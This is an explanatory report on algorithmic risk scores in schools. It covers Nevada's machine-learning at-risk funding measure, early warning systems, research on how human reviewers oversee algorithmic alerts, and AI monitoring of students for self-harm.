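Wisconsin schools could ignore the risk score, but Nevada wrote one into its school funding formula. It was the first state to do so with a measure based on machine learning, according to *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025). The measure, called the GRAD score, comes from Infinite Campus, which supplies the state's student-records software. It uses about 70 facts about a student's marks, attendance, behaviour and home circumstances to estimate how likely the student is to graduate on time. The company's founder told Education Week (2024) that it was "like a credit score". It runs from 50 to 150 and can change from day to day.

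Nevada used to count students as "at risk" if they qualified for free or reduced-price school lunches. A 2023 law redefined the term to mean the fifth of students who most need help to graduate. The Nevada Independent reported that this meant a GRAD score of 72 or lower. The figures below come from the Nevada Department of Education's *At-Risk Definition History*.

| | Lunch eligibility, fiscal year 2022 | GRAD score, fiscal year 2024 |
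|---|---|---|
| Students counted | 247,286 | 63,325 |
| Extra money per student | $243 | $3,137 |
| Total | $60.3 million | $198.7 million |

Another table from the Nevada Department of Education puts the lunch-based count at 271,618, but by either figure, about three-quarters of those students are missing from the new count. The new count also omits some students with low scores, because the state left out those who already brought their schools money for special education or for learning English.

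The change altered both the meaning of "at risk" and the number of students it covered. New America's *When Students Get Lost in the Algorithm* (2024) describes it as a move from family income to predicted graduation as the basis for the label. A poor student whom the model predicts will graduate no longer brings her school any at-risk funding, even if she is hungry or has nowhere quiet to work.

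It's harder to say which districts lost. In Washoe County, which includes Reno, the number of students counted as at-risk fell from 17,991 to 4,912, but the district's at-risk funding rose from $4.3 million to $15.4 million because the amount per student grew so much. The next year the count fell again, to 3,147, and the district lost a third of that funding.

Educate Nevada Now (2024), an advocacy group, told the state's Commission on School Funding that officials had decided how many students they wanted to pay for and then chosen a definition to fit. This criticism is hard to dismiss because the law defines the category as the bottom fifth of students, so it would stay the same size even if every student in Nevada improved or got worse. The group wanted the state to raise the cut-off over time until it covered everyone in need.

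Officials replied that the old measure was too broad. Education Week (2024) reported wide agreement in Nevada that lunch eligibility was an imprecise proxy for need, and by 2023–24 82 per cent of the state's students were eligible. Department staff gave the Commission the same explanation in September 2025 and said that the lunch count included more students than the state's limited money was meant for, according to Citizen Portal's *Commission to review 'at-risk' definition* (2025), an automated summary of the meeting. There is a case for giving more money to fewer students, since $243 per student would pay for only a few hours of tutoring a year, but that doesn't show that this score is a good way to select them.

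### What the Nevada review found

The State Board of Education asked for an analysis in December 2024, which Tanner and colleagues did for WestEd, a research organisation. They found that the score mostly selects students other measures would also identify. Of the students it designated, 96 per cent were eligible for free or reduced-price lunches, and 60 per cent scored at the lowest level in English, compared with 26 per cent of other students. It designated 46 per cent of Black students, 23 per cent of Hispanic students and 9 per cent of white students.

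Tanner and colleagues argue that the score directs money more precisely than a broad category such as poverty or foster care, but only if the algorithm is accurate. The overlap between low GRAD scores and low test results is reassuring, but it doesn't show that students with low GRAD scores later fail to graduate. Wisconsin's system passed a test of whether its predictions matched actual graduation outcomes. Nevada's score should be tested the same way, because nearly $200 million a year depends on it.

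The membership of the group also changed quickly. Of the 63,047 students in the group in 2022–23, 47 per cent were no longer in it a year later. Some had left the state's schools, but 27 per cent left the group because their scores had changed. If Nevada had used enrolment in public assistance programmes instead, only 12 per cent would have left because their status changed. The statewide total fell by less than 4 per cent, but local changes varied widely. The count fell by 49 from 53,670 in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, and by 36 per cent in Washoe.

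Schools can't easily hire a counsellor on money that may vanish after a year. Educate Nevada Now's *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage* objects that the formula also penalizes success, because a school loses the extra funding for a student who improves with its help. Missing data can affect the count too. Company officials told Education Week that the system has less information to work with when a school leaves data out, or when a student arrives from a state that doesn't use Infinite Campus.

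One of the review's findings suggests that the students at greatest risk may not be those who benefit most from support. Nevada gives extra support to its lowest-rated schools, which 39 per cent of its at-risk students attend. Tanner and colleagues estimated that this support raised maths and English results, particularly in Clark County, but that at-risk students, those with the lowest scores, gained somewhat less than their classmates. The finding is limited to this support package and these tests.

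Nevada has since been looking for a better definition of at-risk students. In June 2025, a State Board subcommittee discussed combining several test results into one index, but the Nevada Department of Education's *At-Risk Subcommittee Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that the law still required the state to identify a fifth of students. In October, the subcommittee put a proposed new definition on its agenda. The funding formula still provided extra money for at-risk students in early 2026, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *CCSD will have $50M less to fund schools next school year*. By November the debate had widened, and *What's behind Nevada's K-12 funding crisis, and how can it be fixed?* (Hernandez, 2026) reported proposals to make funding more stable for districts with falling enrolment.

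### Alerts that come with help

Several studies have tested what happens when someone acts on the alerts, and their results are more encouraging than Wisconsin's. The largest randomised trial in schools is by Faria and colleagues (2017). As Perdomo and colleagues describe it, the trial covered 73 schools in three Midwestern states, with roughly 38,000 students, and assigned about half of the schools to adopt an early warning system. A year later, fewer students in those schools were chronically absent. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that fewer students also failed courses. The trial found no effect on suspensions or on the share of students with low grade averages, and many schools had trouble implementing the system. Mac Iver and colleagues (2019) reached similar conclusions in a two-year trial with 41 schools.

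One year is too short to see whether students graduate, so these trials can't contradict the uncertain result from Wisconsin. Fewer absences are a good sign, since staff can improve attendance within weeks by phoning home. But these systems also track absences, and staff who watch that figure every week may reduce it without improving much else.

In *Stabilising Learner Trajectories*, Susnjak, Bakhshov and Mathrani (2025) evaluated a system at Massey University in New Zealand. Every day, a model trained on 250,000 student records estimates how likely each student is to complete their qualification. The support team decides whom to contact, using this estimate as one of its main guides. Team members email, phone or text the student, and may offer guidance or a referral.

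The evaluation covered 1,859 students who received this support between 2022 and 2024, most of them only once. It compared them with unsupported students on the same programme and in the same mode of study who had similar scores, marks and backgrounds. The supported students failed significantly fewer courses and earned higher grades. They also seemed to progress faster towards their qualifications, but that result was too uncertain to rely on.

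A student who answers the phone in May is still studying, whereas an apparently similar student may have given up in March without telling anyone. Comparing the two would make almost any phone call look effective. Susnjak and colleagues reduced this bias by matching students on the previous month's score. The daily score falls when a student stops using the learning platform, so matching removes many of the students who had already given up.

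Matching can't remove differences that nobody measured, though. The support team chose whom to contact and may have favoured students who seemed likely to respond. One of the three researchers also works in the university's student services, and another developed the model. A randomised trial would avoid the selection problem, and Susnjak and colleagues describe one by Herodotou and colleagues (2020). Students with a predicted 31 to 40 per cent chance of completing were randomly assigned to receive a motivational contact or not. Significantly more of the contacted students stayed on.

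Herodotou and colleagues' result is good evidence that a short, friendly message can help students in the middle of the risk range. It doesn't show that the message would work for students with a 5 per cent chance, or that the students selected by score were those who would gain most. The other studies have a similar gap, because they compare a package of scores, staff time and support with ordinary practice or with no recorded support. The phone call alone might have produced the whole benefit. To test what the scores add, researchers could give two groups of schools the same number of tutoring places, then assign the places by risk score in one group and by teacher referral in the other.

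## What does an educator's review add, and what makes it work?

In the imaginary school system with 1,000 students, the early warning system sends staff 205 alerts, and 70 of them are correct. Suppose educators must review every alert before anyone offers the student help. They dismiss 60 per cent of the 135 false alerts, or 81 students, but also 20 per cent of the correct ones, or 14 students. That leaves 110 alerts, of which 56 (51 per cent) are correct.

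The reviewers have raised the share of correct flags from about a third to about a half. They have also raised the number of missed students from 30 to 44, because they rejected the flags on 14 students who will fail. The original 30 were never flagged, so reviewers who see only flagged students cannot find them.

Reviewing the 205 cases takes about 68 hours at 20 minutes each, or about 10 hours at three minutes each. Three minutes is barely enough to open a student's record, so a reviewer with that little time may well approve everything. The table compares both kinds of review with no review, and with a higher threshold that flags only 110 students (on the same bell-curve assumption as before).

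| | Flags left | Correct | False alarms | Missed students | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 205 | 70 (34%) | 135 | 30 | none |
| 20 minutes a case | 110 | 56 (51%) | 54 | 44 | 68 hours |
| 3 minutes a case, everything approved | 205 | 70 (34%) | 135 | 30 | 10 hours |
| Higher threshold, no review | 110 | 52 (47%) | 58 | 48 | none |

The bottom row weakens the case for using review as a filter. Raising the threshold takes a few minutes and does almost as well as 68 hours of careful review. The reviewers keep four more of the students who will fail, which takes about 17 hours of work for each one. Better reviewers would widen that gap, but only if they know something that isn't in the score, because rereading the same marks and attendance mostly repeats what the model has done.

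The value of those 68 hours also depends on what an alert leads to. If it leads to a fifteen-minute conversation, reviewing the alert takes longer than having the conversation, and staff may as well talk to all 205 students. If it leads to ten hours of tutoring, dismissing 95 alerts frees 950 hours. Reviewers also learn which help would suit a student, which the table leaves out and a different threshold can't provide.

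### How reviewers go wrong

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. Nora's head of year makes an error of commission by telling her to work harder because the screen shows "low engagement", when her finished homework is on a colleague's desk. They make an error of omission by not looking into a classmate who copies his answers, because no alert appeared. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, review research that links automation bias to time pressure and complex tasks. People show less of it when they have to account to others for their decisions.

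Reviewers can also trust a system too little. Someone who has seen a tool make mistakes may start to ignore it even when it is more accurate than they are, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in work such as flying and medical diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, and algorithm aversion in forecasting, such as predicting how students will do on a business degree. An early warning system makes forecasts, so a school should watch for both.

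Selective override means departing from a system's recommendation for some people but not for others in the same position. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes American judges using scores that estimate whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. The judges often overrode recommendations to release people and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, though each override may have looked reasonable on its own.

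A school could easily repeat this pattern. A head of year might dismiss an alert about a polite student from a family the school knows well, but act on an identical alert about a boy with a reputation for bad behaviour. The overall rate of wrongful dismissals would not show this. If reviewers wrongly dismiss 14 of the 70 correct flags, the rate is 20 per cent, even if 11 of those 14 students come from one neighbourhood.

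Approval by routine, often called rubber-stamping, can happen even when reviewers don't trust the system. They approve because they have only three minutes, or because dismissing an alert requires a written explanation and approving it takes one click. A careful reviewer would also approve most alerts from a very accurate system, so a high approval rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping. But only 34 per cent of the alerts in the example are correct, so a reviewer who approves 95 per cent of them can't be telling good alerts from bad ones.

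### The case against relying on review

Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone. Others require officials to keep their discretion, and the strictest call for "meaningful" oversight, in which a person understands the system, can overrule it and considers all the relevant information.

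He argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. A person who merely signs off each decision satisfies the first. The second depends on people overriding an algorithm when it is wrong, but studies mostly find that their overrides make decisions worse. Even "meaningful" oversight can fail, because explanations can increase people's trust in a wrong recommendation, and automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to check. In London, police officers judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

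Green also describes experiments with simulated court cases in which judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to the other factors they were supposed to consider. A head of year who opens an alert showing 0.34 might likewise spend the whole review on whether Nora will fail and never ask whether tutoring would help her.

His second objection is political. A promise of human review reassures the public that a flawed system is safe to use, and when something goes wrong, front-line staff take the blame even though they had little power over how the system worked. Green argues that an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that needs many overrides. He would require agencies to justify each system in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to win public approval before using it.

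That requirement would be good for schools, which often buy a system first and decide who will read the alerts later. But Green's pessimism about reviewers relies heavily on evidence up to 2021 from courts, policing and laboratory experiments. Later evidence, and some from the same period, is more mixed.

### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average results divided by the spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

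People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). In a typical experiment, using only the better performer would therefore have given more accurate results.

The average combines two opposite effects. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks.

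| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. On this account, people who can barely tell a fake review from a real one also can't tell a good AI recommendation from a bad one.

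The problem persists with newer AI. In October 2026 the same team published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an analysis of 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain. Because the analysis excludes simple predictive models, the 2024 results are more relevant to early warning systems.

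The two analyses disagree about whether explanations from AI help. The 2024 analysis found that they made no significant difference, while the 2026 analysis found that people gained more when the AI gave explanations. Both give some support to having people and AI handle different parts of a task, though the 2024 analysis included only three experiments of that kind. The 2026 analysis found larger gains in experiments that divided work this way, but the researchers warn that other features of those experiments might be responsible.

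In a school, the value of an educator's review depends on which task the educator takes on. A head of year who re-estimates Nora's chance of failing from the same file is probably in the same position as the people judging hotel reviews. A school could sensibly use the model to choose whose file to open first, and have an educator who can talk to Nora work out the cause and the remedy.

### Staff who saw the wrong scores

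Most experiments use volunteers and invented stakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied experienced staff making real decisions at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, the workers saw a risk score from 1 to 20. When one part of the score reached 18, the screen marked the case for mandatory investigation, and only a supervisor could approve a decision not to investigate.

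The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the system had shown some workers incorrect scores. The researchers calculated the correct scores and compared them with what the workers had done.

Workers investigated 66 per cent of the cases marked mandatory, and 57 per cent of those the system had marked mandatory by mistake. They did better with scores that were too low. Among cases that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher, compared with around 30 per cent of the others. Social workers then visited the families, and opened a case or provided services in more than half of the investigated cases whose scores had been too low, but in only 15 per cent of the other investigated cases.

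These workers clearly didn't follow the scores blindly, but they did take them into account, since their decisions tracked the correct scores more closely after the tool arrived. They still investigated more than half of the families the system wrongly marked, compared with about 45 per cent of all cases, and a needless investigation is a serious intrusion.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest three reasons the staff resisted as well as they did. They could still hear the allegation and look up the original records, where the missing facts were correct. They had learned the job before the tool existed. And the tool gave them only a number, without a summary that might have discouraged them from looking further. The study can't separate these causes, and the error it tested was unusually easy to catch. Noticing that a score seems to ignore a family's long history is much easier than noticing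 that a model with correct inputs is wrong about one child.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial in another American county that tested whether such scores help children. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For randomly selected families, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk of a child entering foster care within two years (N = 4,681). Teams didn't have to look at the score or follow it. They consulted it in at least 73 per cent of the decisions where it was available.

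Children in the group with scores had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams did not investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores. The teams' written notes suggest that, with the score, they no longer had to search through a family's history and could focus on what had changed recently. Grimon and Mills think the teams may also have considered which children would benefit from an investigation, as a school should consider which students would benefit from tutoring.

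The result is the best evidence here that professionals can use risk scores well, and it weakens Green's general claim. However, the trial directly tested only what a score adds to a team's judgement. Testing what the team adds to the score would have required a group in which the algorithm decided alone, which was neither legal nor practical. The researchers instead estimated that comparison statistically and found that teams with scores would probably have done better than the algorithm alone.

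### Alerts during a lesson

The strongest classroom study concerns much smaller decisions. In some mathematics lessons, students work with an AI tutor, software that sets problems and responds to each step, while the teacher walks around helping. *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education* (Holstein and Aleven, 2021) describes Lumilo, smart glasses that show the teacher a symbol above each student's head. A red question mark, for example, means the student probably won't master a skill without help beyond the software. The teacher can select a student to see recent mistakes. The teacher is a human on the loop, because the tutor keeps teaching unless the teacher steps in.

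After four pilot studies, the researchers ran an experiment with 343 middle-school students in 18 classes, taught by eight experienced teachers. They randomly assigned each class to one of three conditions, in which the teacher wore no glasses, a reduced version that could show a student's screen from a distance but gave no alerts, or the full version. Students took a test on linear equations, spent two lessons with the AI tutor and took another test. The analysis covers the 286 students who attended throughout.

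Students learned most when their teacher had the full version. With the alerts, teachers spent much more of their time on students who started with low scores, and those students gained more than similar students in the other classes. Students who started with high scores did about as well in every condition. Visits lasted about 24 seconds on average, and teachers often just asked a question, such as what the student should do next, or offered encouragement.

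Part of the benefit came from students seeing their teacher wear the glasses. The Hechinger Report's *The psychological impact of student surveillance on learning* describes how they then worked harder and gamed the software less, whether or not the teacher was using the glasses. The reduced version let the researchers separate this effect from that of the alerts. If they had only compared classes with and without a dashboard, both effects would have appeared to come from the software.

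The experiment lasted two lessons, so we can't tell from it whether the gains would last a school year. Vincent Aleven now has a federal grant of almost $2 million, running until June 2027, to develop and pilot a smart-glasses tool that gives teachers real-time information, according to the Institute of Education Sciences' *Effects of Mixed-Reality, Real-Time Analytics Teacher Tools on Teachers and Student Learning* (2024).

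A teacher can improve the response to an alert even when the alert is accurate. During the pilots, Lumilo indicated that a seventh-grader might be off task. The teacher knew this was out of character and asked how the student was feeling. The student had just gone through a breakup, and the teacher offered a day off from maths. The student probably was off task, so overriding the alert wouldn't have helped.

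The conditions were also unusually favourable for the teachers. They could see the student while they read the alert, could check it against the student's actual mistakes, and lost half a minute if it was wrong. A head of year with 205 alerts covering all of last month has none of these advantages unless the school provides them.

### What a reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions that a person must meet to oversee an AI system effectively. Epistemic access means understanding the situation and the system well enough. Causal power is the ability to change what happens. Self-control includes being able to keep one's attention on the task, and fitting intentions are motives that suit the role. On this account, all four are necessary, so more of one can't make up for the lack of another. In a school, this means an educator who reviews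 AI decisions needs knowledge, authority, time and suitable motives.

A reviewer needs to know about both the student and the software. A form tutor may know that Nora does her homework on paper but not that the label counts only logins, while a data manager may know what the label counts but never have met Nora. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for designing oversight (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), the relevant facts have to be available to the reviewer, who then has to notice them and interpret them correctly. A school can fail at the first step by showing the head of year a red label without the attendance record behind it.

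A reviewer's authority has to include the practical means to act, as well as the option to dismiss an AI's output. Gaube and colleagues distinguish a reviewer's capability to intervene from the feasibility of the intervention. The head of year may have full permission to send Nora to a tutor after school, but can't arrange it if the tutor has no free hour.

In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. A school that asks educators to sign off on AI decisions without giving them a meaningful choice gets signatures from people who don't feel answerable for those decisions. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers in this position can become scapegoats.

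Time is the easiest condition to calculate and probably the one schools most often neglect. If staff can spare only about 31 hours, they can spend 20 minutes on each of the 92 alerts sent at the higher threshold in the earlier example. The system misses 53 students at that threshold, and staff would miss about nine more by dismissing correct flags. In the same time, staff could spend nine minutes on each of the 205 alerts sent at the lower threshold. The better choice depends on how much worse reviews get as they get shorter, which a school can test by trying both options on last year's cases.

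Motivating reviewers is harder. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. The tutors taught statistics and had to oversee an AI learning assistant used by 159 students. Each week they read at least five anonymous conversations and wrote feedback on how the assistant had behaved.

The workload was manageable, and the tutors were free to do the job in their own way, but the repetition and the feeling that nothing came of their work wore them down. Their feedback changed the assistant only once, in the ninth week. They were also unsure what counted as good behaviour. One tutor realised they had seen the same thing as a problem in one chat and as a good thing in another.

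The researchers then changed the software. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to read made the work more interesting, and a page for sharing odd cases gave them a sense of community. But the tutors still doubted that their feedback mattered, and Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface can't fix this, because reviewers need to find out what their interventions did. The study included only eight tutors and measured how they experienced the work, not how many errors they caught. Still, a counsellor who never hears what happened to the students on last term's list has much the same reason to stop reading carefully.

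*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) makes the related argument that satisfying work should make the right intentions more likely. But satisfying work can't guarantee them. If a school praises staff for clearing alerts within 24 hours, they will focus on meeting that deadline, not necessarily on reviewing each alert carefully.

### A procedure for reviewing alerts

The steps below put those conditions into practice. They draw mostly on research outside schools, and schools should test them before making them compulsory.

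Reviewers should record their own judgement before they look at the score. For Nora, the head of year would read the attendance record and the form tutor's comments, write down how worried they are and what they would do, and then look at her score of 0.34. The order could matter because, as Faas and colleagues explain, a person can only assess a system if their judgement is at least partly independent of it, and they gradually lose that independence once they see the case through the system's categories. The evidence for this step isn't conclusive, since the social workers in Grimon and Mills's trial did well with the score available during their discussion.

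Hiding the score from the head of year conceals very little, because they know that every student on the list scored above 0.30. The school can mix in some students whom the system didn't flag. If it added 50 of them to the 205, the reviewer would still guess that most had alerts but couldn't be certain about any one student. Reviewing the extra cases would take nearly 17 hours and would also help check whether the system had missed students.

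Someone should talk to the student before any decision that is hard to undo. The conversation should start with what has changed, because asking "Why are you disengaged?" assumes the label is right. It should mainly help decide what support to offer, since interviews have a poor record of improving forecasts.

The reviewer then records the reason for the decision in a form that someone else can check. For example, "She takes her brother to school, her form tutor confirmed it, and she needs support after 3.30" states a fact, its source and what follows from it, whereas "She seems fine" gives a colleague nothing to check. Reviewers should also have to explain approvals. If only dismissals need an explanation, staff have an incentive to agree with the software because it saves them time.

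It must also be clear who makes the decision. Discussing difficult cases in a group may help, as it seems to have done in the child protection trial. But when Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found that two people with formal oversight of the same system could each leave the responsibility to the other. A school can have several people discuss a case and still name one person to decide.

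Someone other than the reviewers should track the overrides. Every term, they would count how often each reviewer dismisses alerts and check whether dismissals are more common for some groups of students. At the end of the year, they would compare the dismissals with students' results. This comparison is fairly easy to interpret because students whose alerts were wrongly dismissed will mostly have gone without the extra help. Approved alerts are harder to judge, since a student who passed might not have needed help or might have passed because of the tutoring.

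In the worked example, 14 of the 95 students whose alerts the reviewers dismissed go on to fail (about 15 per cent), compared with about 4 per cent of students the system never flagged. A dismissed alert is therefore no reason to stop following a student's progress, and a second review a month later would be well worthwhile.

Patterns in the overrides should reach people who can change the system. Gaube and colleagues distinguish oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, in which people review many cases and then change the model or the way it is used. If reviewers keep dismissing alerts about students who share a laptop, the school should ask the vendor to stop treating logins as a measure of effort. Otherwise staff will correct the same mistake every week and are likely to resent the job.

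A school can test whether reviewers notice errors by planting some in the cases they review. Closed cases from earlier years are best, so that no current student ends up with a false record. One case might show zero attendance because a register never uploaded, much like the fault in Allegheny County. Another might have correct data but someone else's score. Reviewers should know that these tests happen, but not which cases are tests. If they approve nearly all the planted errors, the review is a formality, and the school should first examine how much time it gives them.

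The tests should include some cases with no score. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether staff who had never worked without the tool would resist its errors as well as experienced staff did. Gaube and colleagues raise a similar concern about AI in general, that it can erode the expertise people need to oversee it. A new head of year who has only worked from a ranked list may never learn to spot a struggling student without one.

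The last step is to look at students the system didn't flag. In the example there are 795 of them, and 30 will fail. A random sample of 50 would contain about two of the 30, and has roughly a one in seven chance of containing none. A sample this small can reveal a gross fault in the system, such as a whole class with missing data, but it is a slow way to find individual students the system missed.

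Asking teachers is quicker than sampling. Every half term, each form tutor could name any student they are worried about who isn't on the list, and students could also ask for help without waiting for an alert. The classmate who copies his answers has only a one-in-sixteen chance of being sampled, but a teacher may have seen him struggle at the board.

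## How does human review work when an alert concerns self-harm or crisis?

An alert about suicide may leave only minutes to decide what to do, while a head of year can spend several days deciding what to do about a student who may fail. The alert may also arrive on a Saturday night, when nobody who knows the student is at work. Schools that monitor for self-harm therefore share the decision with people outside the school, including company staff, parents and police officers.

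### From a typed message to a phone call

Monitoring software scans what students write and search for on school accounts and devices. Bark's software covers emails, web searches and conversations in shared documents, according to *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors*. Gaggle, another American company, monitors about 6 million students in roughly 1,500 districts. In *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*, an investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press, Bryan and Lurye (2025) explain that Gaggle's software monitors a student's school account at all hours, even on a personal computer.

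Suppose that at 11.40 on a Saturday night someone types "I can't do this any more" into a chat on Tomas's school account. Gaggle's model flags the words and sends a screenshot to a company reviewer. If the reviewer thinks the message might be serious, Gaggle alerts the school, and it also phones school officials if the danger seems imminent. If nobody answers, which is rare, Gaggle may ask the police for a welfare check, in which an officer goes to see whether the student is safe.

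| Who acts | What they have to go on | How well they know Tomas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The text on his account | Not at all |
| Company reviewer | A screenshot | Not at all |
| School official on call | The alert, and perhaps his file | Well, if it happens to be his counsellor |
| Parent | Whatever the school tells them | Very well, except for what he hides from them |
| Police officer | An address and a reason for the visit | Usually not at all |

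One of the sisters who share Tomas's laptop may have typed the message. His mother would think of that at once, but the reviewer has no way of knowing that the laptop is shared. The reviewer is a person who checks the alert before the school hears about it, but isn't an educator and has never met Tomas.

Some monitoring companies don't appear to have people review alerts. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies and found that only six mentioned a team of people who review automated alerts. The true number may be higher, because the study counts Gaggle among the companies without reviewers. Gaggle says "trained safety professionals" screen flagged material, while a lawsuit by students in Lawrence, Kansas, alleges that it outsources the work to contractors, according to the AI Incident Database.

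In Britain, Senso's *Safeguarding, Classroom Management and IT Tools for Schools* advertises human review together with tools for the school's designated safeguarding lead, the staff member responsible for child protection. That person is much more likely to know the student, at least during term.

### What districts have counted

The best public figures come from journalists. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), written for the Associated Press, found that companies do not disclose their false-alarm rates, so outsiders can learn the rates only where a district tracks them. The table combines Lurye's figures with those from the earlier investigation. All four districts used Gaggle.

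| District | Period | Alerts | What is known about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | 10 months | More than 1,200 | Officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues |
| Vancouver, Washington | October 2023 to October 2024 | Alerts about nearly 2,200 students, a tenth of enrolment | One counsellor said the district contacts parents immediately in about half of cases |
| Owasso, Oklahoma | 2023–24 school year | Close to 1,000, including 281 for suicide | The district doesn't measure how well the software works |
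| Polk County, Florida | Four years | Nearly 500 | 72 involuntary hospitalisations |

In Lawrence, nearly 800 alerts were nonissues, and more than 200 of those were about homework. Spending 15 minutes on each nonissue would take staff about 200 hours. The software flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay containing the words "mental health". It also mistook photography students' pictures for nudity and deleted them, and the school called those students to the principal's office. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alarms, but this may also have caused the software to miss more students.

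A nonissue is also only an official's judgment at the time. Some of those students may have been in trouble but convinced the official that they were fine, and the count can't show how many. None of the four districts' figures includes students in crisis whom the software never flagged.

The figures don't allow a fair comparison between districts either. Polk County has more than 100,000 students and reported about 125 alerts a year, while Vancouver's alerts covered about one in ten students. Relative to enrolment, Vancouver's figure is roughly 80 times as high. Differences in student safety are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Polk's figure came from the district's school safety programme, which may have received only the alerts that seemed most serious.

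About one in seven Polk alerts led to an involuntary hospitalisation under the Baker Act, a Florida law that lets authorities require a mental health evaluation for people who pose a risk to themselves or others. Some of those evaluations may have saved lives, but a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that many children remember them as traumatic and damaging. Nobody has published how many of the 72 children needed an evaluation.

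### The case for monitoring

Littleton Public Schools in Colorado lost six students to suicide in four years. In EdTech Magazine's *How Digital Monitoring Became One School District’s Warning System* (2025), the district says the pandemic then removed the casual check-ins in which staff might have noticed a student in trouble. Students' online activity became the main way to reach those who were struggling, and the district now employs someone full-time to investigate alerts. An investigator within the district has an advantage over a distant reviewer because they can learn which students write dark fiction and which counsellor to call.

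Counsellors elsewhere also value the alerts. One in Vancouver told Bryan and Lurye that families often don't know their child is struggling until the school calls. Another said even a false alarm lets her meet a student she might not have met otherwise. In the Highline district near Seattle, a student who may have been a victim of trafficking wrote messages for staff to read, knowing that Gaggle would pass them on. Lawrence officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

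GoGuardian says its Beacon software has protected nearly 20,000 students from physical harm since 2020 and that counties using it have 26 per cent lower youth suicide rates, according to The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*. GoGuardian also takes some credit for a fall in student suicides in Neosho, Missouri, from an average of two a year to none.

Neosho's figures are weak evidence on their own. A district that averages two deaths a year would have none in about one year out of seven by chance. Districts also tend to buy such software after an unusually bad period, when the number would probably fall anyway. A long run without a death would be harder to attribute to luck, but the district may also have hired counsellors or made other changes. The comparison between counties has a similar problem, since counties that pay for monitoring may also have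 more doctors and better-funded schools.

Bryan and Lurye report that no independent research has shown that monitoring reduces suicide or violence. When IndyStar asked the companies about this in 2026 for *Schools can monitor students to the keystroke. Is it worth it?*, a Lightspeed representative said the company was considering commissioning outside research. Gaggle's founder pointed to a survey in which school leaders who were already customers approved of the product.

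A proper test would be large but possible. To reliably detect a 26 per cent reduction, researchers would need about 200 expected deaths in the comparison group. At Neosho's earlier rate, they would have to follow about 100 districts without the software for a year, and another 100 with it. Most districts have far fewer deaths, so the trial would need more districts or more years. Gaggle's 1,500 districts would be enough to start. Researchers could get results sooner by counting how many students reached a counsellor or needed emergency care.

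The research organisation RAND interviewed parents, advocates and school staff for a 2023 report, also published as *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024). According to K-12 Dive, the report found that monitoring had identified some students at imminent risk whom schools would otherwise have missed, but that people worried about accuracy, oversight and the privacy of sensitive data. It found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. The individual cases are believable, but nobody knows how many there are or whether the benefits outweigh the harm.

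Monitoring can also help only if someone has time to respond. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the RAND report, told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school without enough counsellors. Education Week's *Spotlight on Creating Safe Heavens* (2025) reports that about 40 per cent of principals in a RAND survey published that year said it was hard to ensure that students received appropriate care. Vancouver's contract with Gaggle cost $328,036 for three school years, about as much as one extra counsellor, according to the reporters. There is no trial to guide districts in choosing between the two.

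### Speed against context

Gaggle's founder told IndyStar that the median time between a student typing a suicide note and a call to the school is about seven minutes. Nobody outside the company has checked this figure, and it doesn't include the time the school takes to reach the student. If a person can review a message that quickly, reading the rest of the conversation would add very little delay.

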